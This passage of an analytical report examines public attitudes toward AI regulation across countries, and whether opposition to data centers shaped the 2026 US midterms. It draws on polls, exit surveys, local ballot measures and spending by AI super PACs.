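- whether the aim was to protect people's safety or to promote innovation
- whether governments or technology firms would write the rules
- whether the rules would be national or international

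People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its aim was to promote safety rather than innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. They preferred governments to firms overall, but had no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace. If anger at employers or technology companies drove opinion, one would expect people to insist on government control especially there.

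Safety appealed more strongly to people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally. It appealed less to an elite group with high incomes, degrees and managerial or professional jobs, perhaps because they expected to gain from innovation. This group also preferred governments to firms more strongly than other people did, so they were more likely to want AI regulated. The links with income and perceived risk are only correlations, unlike the effect of a proposal's aim.

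People can also want AI regulated without disliking it. China, Britain and the United States were the three countries most in favor of regulation, but GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* notes that people in China are often more positive about AI than people in the West. In China, the preference for safety over innovation was too small to be statistically significant. Brazilians slightly preferred that technology firms, rather than governments, write the rules, which suggests that they don't see AI mainly as a project of greedy companies.

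### How much can a few dozen countries show?

Country comparisons can rule out simple explanations more easily than they can confirm complicated ones. Prices, growth, inequality, age, trust and democracy all vary together, and no survey covers enough countries to separate their effects. Even with 47 countries, researchers can reliably detect only correlations stronger than about 0.3. If they test 20 economic indicators, they should also expect about one to look significant by chance.

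Part of the gap in concern between Americans and others could come from how the surveys were done. In 2025 Pew interviewed people face to face in Argentina, Brazil, India and Turkey, but by phone in most of the richer countries. It used standing panels of people who had agreed to take surveys only in the United States and Australia, which were both among the most concerned countries. Some people may be more willing to be negative on a screen than to an interviewer.

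A pattern between countries may also be reversed within them. People in richer countries worry more about AI, but in about half of the countries Pew surveyed, people with less education, who usually earn less, worried more. Greece was one of the five most concerned countries and had one of the highest youth unemployment rates in Europe, but only 18% of Greeks under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 59% of those 50 and older.

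Most disagreement about AI is between people in the same country. Bautista and colleagues calculated that differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in views about jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery, so differences in inflation between countries could explain at most 7%. Following the same countries over several years would be more informative, because researchers could check whether concern grew most where living costs did, and lasting differences in culture or translation would matter less.

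## Did the anger change votes in 2026?

At the start of 2026, AI looked unlikely to matter much in that year's elections. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's January polling, though it was rising faster than any other. Many Americans had also disliked social media for years without basing their votes on it.

On November 3, Democrats won control of Congress. Many of their candidates had campaigned against data centers, and voters in dozens of towns rejected data centers directly. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that anger over data centers helped the Democrats. Others think Democrats would have won anyway, because voters were mainly angry about prices and President Trump.

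### An experiment with political speeches

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether politicians could gain support by talking about AI. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. About 3,300 of them, the control group, read no speech. The others read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician:

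- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement said the future was uncertain and promised some of each.

Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They could also sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares.

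| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want politicians to act, but no more willing to do anything themselves. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did. Part of this gap may be due to the survey's design, because the link came only at the end. The signatures also couldn't be matched to the statement each signer had read, so the experiment shows how the statements changed people's intentions but not whether they changed the number of signatures.

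When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in what they wanted politicians to do.

Battiston and colleagues give several reasons why parties have little to gain from AI as an issue. Populist parties do best with issues that push people to extremes, but these speeches mostly moved people away from the view they started with. Of those who signed on the website, 52% chose the balanced petition. Warnings about AI also created little demand for mainstream parties' usual remedies. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, regulation and education, and by similar amounts. Parties also don't know which voters to appeal to, because it is unclear who will gain and who will lose from AI in the long run.

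This explains fairly well why neither American party made AI a major issue in 2024. But the speeches were about jobs and the economy in general. Residents who object to a data center can make a specific demand because they know where it would be built and which officials could stop it. In 2026, candidates found it easier to campaign on data centers than on the future of work.

### Candidates who ran against data centers

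Opinion of data centers worsened quickly in the year before the election. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll by the climate news site Heatmap in which 44% of Americans supported building them and 42% opposed it. By August 2026, campaigns were running ads about data centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Texas ad that opened with someone asking a chatbot why their electric bill was going up.

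Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control. All three winners had taken a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after calling for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) adds that James Talarico, who won the state's Senate race, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that may cost Texas $3.3 billion.

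In Ohio, Amy Acton won the governor's race and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat. Brown had called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

Many Republican candidates also turned against data centers when they saw that their own voters opposed the projects, while Trump kept urging states to build them, NPR (2026) reported in September. In Festus, Missouri, residents were fighting a $6 billion project. A Republican who criticized how officials had communicated about it won a county primary against several Republicans who had said nothing on record about the project, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*.

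The Democrats' victories are weak evidence that data centers won them votes, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (2026) reports that voters in the NBC News exit poll preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration. The advocacy group Climate Power publicized a Hart Research poll that gave Democrats a 21-point lead on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), but a party that leads on nearly every issue would probably lead on that one too. Most voters in one large survey were also exhausted and exasperated by the president, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

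### What voters told pollsters

Critics of data centers also did well in the elections of November 2025, but Fortune (2025) noted afterward that no exit poll had yet shown whether people were thinking about data centers when they voted. Several large surveys in 2026 included that question.

The economy was the leading issue in the 2026 midterms. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, found that it ranked first among voters in both parties a month before the election. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

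Data centers came well behind, but how far behind depends on the question. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects results from several surveys. Lundry also built a tracker for the local ballot measures. The last row of the table comes from an NBC News poll cited by the libertarian magazine Reason.

| Survey | What people said about AI data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, asked directly | Candidates' positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
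| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% |
| TrueDot, after a yes-or-no question | Candidates' positions influenced their vote | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot | Most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |

The two TrueDot results on candidates' positions come from an experiment in a survey of 1,952 registered voters on October 29. The firm divided the voters into two halves at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote. It asked the other half whether those positions influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. The share reporting an influence was 57% in the first half and 33% in the second, a difference far too large to be chance.

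People who are asked how much something mattered tend to say it mattered at least a little, so the NBC exit poll, which offered voters degrees of importance, may exaggerate how many had data centers in mind. The TrueDot survey's experiment is worth taking seriously even though OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low figure, because both halves of the sample answered in the same week and differed only in the questions they were asked.

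The label "major factor" is also less informative when voters apply it to nearly every issue. In the NBC exit poll, 90% called government corruption a major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. A voter could call all of these issues major factors but have decided long before on the basis of just one.

### Did opponents of data centers switch parties?

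*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. In Ohio, opponents of local data centers voted for Brown, who also led by a wide margin among people who rated the economy badly (CBS News, 2026).

These results are what one would expect even if data centers changed nobody's vote, because Democrats are more opposed to them. Three polls show the difference between the parties:

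| Poll | Location | Democrats opposed | Independents opposed | Republicans opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, July 2026 | Within 3 miles of home | 53% (Harris voters) | | 33% (Trump voters) |
| University of Massachusetts, August 2026 | Own community | 76% | 67% | 52% |
| CBS News exit poll, November 2026 | Own community | 87% | 78% | 62% |

The July figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* and the August ones from Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The polls used different questions and samples, so the table doesn't show how much opposition grew.

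Party loyalty alone can therefore produce the link, just as it can produce the link between hardship and dislike of AI. If the parties were equal in size and everyone voted for their own party, the CBS percentages would put the Democratic vote at 58% among opponents and about 25% among everyone else.

Republicans abandoning their party over data centers would be a better sign of influence. CBS found that most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Some may have switched their votes. Others may have stayed home, but an exit poll can't detect them because it reaches only people who voted.

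A small number of switchers can still decide a close race. Brown won by about five points, so he would have lost his lead if about 2.5% of voters had chosen Husted instead. If 3% of Ohioans considered data centers the most important issue, as in the national polls, these voters could have decided the race only if nearly all of them would otherwise have voted for Husted. That seems unlikely, since Democrats care more about the issue. But the share in Ohio may have been higher, and an issue can sway undecided voters even if it isn't their top concern.

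University of Massachusetts researchers writing in Talking Points Memo think the Democratic victory and the rejection of data centers are related. They suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt the party. Half of the party's own voters disagreed with Trump in the researchers' August survey, which suggests that Republicans had votes to lose, but the survey can't show how many they lost.

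### Did the AI industry's money fail?

AI and cryptocurrency companies spent a total of $250 million through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). By the morning after the election, news organizations had called twelve of the competitive races these groups had entered, and the super PACs' side had lost nine. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. They could still advertise a good overall record because they had also backed many candidates in safe seats (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

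Much of the money in the competitive races probably came from crypto companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the AI groups separately for The Intercept. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest network, Leading the Future, received much of its funding from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash.

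AI groups were more active in the primaries. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that supports regulation (not the polling firm of the same name), spent $50.7 million on them. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI. He lost the Democratic primary in June, so the industry could claim one prominent success, though Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

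In the general election, most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, as did the groups' biggest bet, in South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called this a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Republicans were losing competitive races whoever funded them. The money wasn't enough to elect these candidates, but the results don't show that voters punished them for taking it. Leading the Future's decision to hold back may be better evidence of how politicians and donors judged the public mood.

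### The local ballot measures

People also voted directly on data centers, and they nearly always chose to restrict them. Lundry counted 47 local measures in ten states, 46 of which went against data centers. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counted 42 questions in eight states, all of which went against data centers.

The two counts agree when compared by type of question. Lundry included five procedural rules that don't mention data centers, such as a required public vote on large developments, while Miklian counted only questions specifically about data centers. The table combines some of Lundry's categories to match Miklian's.

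| Type of question | Lundry's count | Miklian's count | Average vote for restriction, from Lundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes | 10 | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a particular project or site | 6 | 6 | 79% |
| Binding bans, moratoriums and conditions | 26 | 26 | About 74% |
| Procedural rules | 5 | 0 | 51% |
| Total | 47 | 42 | |

The side favoring restrictions lost only once, on a procedural rule. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. They may have disliked the extra bureaucracy without wanting a data center.

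Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), Lundry's tracker, includes measures of this kind because it covers voter-approval requirements written to stop a data center, even if they are worded more generally. Other organizations used different rules and counted 41 measures. Ballotpedia's 41 include a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage, according to Talking Points Memo.

Most of the results were landslides. Across all 47 measures, the restrictive side won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Data centers also lost all 13 votes in which "yes" would have allowed or endorsed them, so people weren't just voting yes to everything. In Wilmington, Ohio, the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the four decisions that had rezoned land for data centers.

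The closest votes were on procedure. In Ohio, Grove City passed its public-vote requirement with 55%, and Sprigg Township adopted zoning with 53%. Sprigg Township residents needed zoning to get any say over a planned data center, but people who strongly oppose a data center may still be reluctant to accept new rules on what they can build on their own land.

These votes crossed party lines. Miklian matched 38 of the 39 places in his count with results from the 2024 presidential election, and 29 of those 38 had voted Republican. Restriction won 82.4% of the vote in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had won 64.7% of the two-party vote, and 79.7% in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had won 77.0%. If Trenton's voters were split between Trump and Harris supporters in 2026 as they were in 2024, at least 74% of the Trump supporters must have chosen restriction, even if every Harris supporter did.

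However, the measures are weak evidence about places where no one had proposed a data center. Many reached the ballot because residents were already fighting one, and 260,000 votes is roughly a quarter of one percent of the number cast in a recent midterm election. The results also don't show how the same people voted for Congress. Someone in Trenton could vote against a data center and for every Republican on the ballot without contradiction.

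### Restrictions that did not wait for the election

Local governments had begun restricting data centers before November. Miklian found 603 moratoriums and other restrictions in 445 counties between January 2017 and October 2026, 534 of them from 2026. He found no record of any data center project in 256 of those counties, so local officials were often acting on the possibility of one, perhaps after seeing a dispute elsewhere.

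Dislike of AI can have political effects even if voters don't change parties, because they can persuade a county council, which can respond within weeks. Data centers need local building permits, which gives councils a power over AI that they didn't have over social media websites.

Counties with a recorded project were most likely to adopt a restriction soon after its announcement. Among the counties whose timing Miklian could compare, 33 adopted their first restriction in the first six months, counting the month of the announcement, and nine did in the next six. Normally, about one county in a thousand adopted its first restriction each month. In the first six months after an announcement, the monthly chance was 1.76 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the general rise in restrictions.

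Miklian argues that acting early also helps stop construction, but his evidence is weaker. In counties that adopted a restriction within six months, developers had started building 18 of 110 projects, or 16%, compared with 47% of other projects. But most of those 110 projects were new, so developers had had less time to start them. Adjusting for month of announcement and project size shrank the gap from about 30 percentage points to 8, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

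The order of events is another problem. Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects. Ten of those cancellations came before the restriction, so it can't have caused them, and six came in the same month. Some restrictions also exempt existing projects. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for new large data centers in March 2026 but let two projects already in the permit process continue.

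Miklian expected restrictions to work best where residents had organized beforehand, and found the opposite. Developers had started 17 of the 71 projects where his sources recorded opposition before the restriction, but only one of the 39 where his sources recorded none. One possible reason is that residents often organize when they learn of a permit application, and a moratorium on new applications may then come too late to affect that project.

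### Was it an election about prices or data centers?

Lundry thinks 2026 was an election about affordability, and that data centers were the part voters could see. People can vote down a large data center that they expect to raise their power bills, which they can't do with grocery prices. In the TrueDot survey, 10% wanted Washington to make data centers a priority in 2027, compared with 38% for the economy and 27% for grocery costs. The leading worry about data centers in the survey was higher electricity bills, at 23%.

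Reason's Christian Britschgi thinks 2026 was a data center election. He cites the local measures and the exit polls, in which most voters called data centers a crucial or major factor. He also argues that critics misread the 3% who named data centers as their top issue, because practically no one would have done so in 2024 and 3% is a large increase for such a specific subject.

Lundry's account fits the surveys better than Britschgi's. Voters consistently ranked prices far above data centers, and Britschgi's majority comes from a type of question that probably inflates the result. Britschgi also accepts that people worry about data centers mainly because of electricity prices, and that no single issue explains the size of the Democratic victory. He and Lundry therefore disagree partly about what to call the same anger.

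But Lundry may overstate how much prices contributed to the local landslides. Only 23% of people in the TrueDot survey named bills as their main worry. When University of Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned their quality of life. Many voters also seem to have wanted more control over what happened in their town. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said politicians not listening affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves.

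Campaign advertising offers some evidence against Britschgi's argument. He reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. He attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Democrats may also have used the issue most in places where they were already behind. Blue Rose's populist videos about AI did win support for Democrats, but the script it published was about jobs, not data centers.

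Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, offers a third interpretation, that voters were fighting back against "tech oligarchs". Ruddock quotes an organizer in El Paso, Texas, on the related issue of fairness. He said rural Texans understood that the politicians closing their schools for lack of money were also giving billions to data centers. People with that complaint may care more about who gets public money than about their own power bills, but a vote against a data center doesn't show which concern motivated it.

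Researchers could measure the effect on the election by checking whether Republicans lost more support between 2024 and 2026 in places near proposed data centers than in similar places elsewhere. The comparison would have to allow for local differences in prices and in how hard each party campaigned. It would still miss any effect that national news about data centers had on voters everywhere.

### AI or the building next door?

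The votes are much better evidence of opinion about local data center construction than of opinion about AI. No town voted on whether people should use chatbots or whether companies should replace workers with software. The NBC exit poll combined "AI and data centers" in one question, so a person worried about either could call the pair a major factor. In the TrueDot survey, 15% named harm from AI as their main worry about data centers, a smaller share than named electricity bills.

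People oppose data centers more when they are closer to home, and a general dislike of AI can't explain the difference. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which people in New Jersey were evenly split on data centers in the country as a whole, at 40% each, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. AI can replace a worker just as easily from a data center in another state, so the 25-point rise in opposition from the country to people's own towns must come mainly from effects that people expect to be local, such as noise, land use and the strain on water and power supplies.

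AI itself still ranked low among voters' concerns. An AP-NORC survey shortly before the election put the economy and living costs well ahead of it, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) found that voters in both parties wanted Congress to concentrate on costs. Candidates did better campaigning about a building that voters could refuse than Bores did campaigning to regulate AI, though one expensive primary is weak evidence. Battiston and colleagues were therefore wrong if they meant that nothing connected with AI could become a campaign issue, but they may still be right about AI's effect on jobs.

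Restricting data centers also does little about many of the things people dislike about AI. A town that refuses a data center can protect its water supply and avoid the noise, but local employers can still buy AI software that runs somewhere else.
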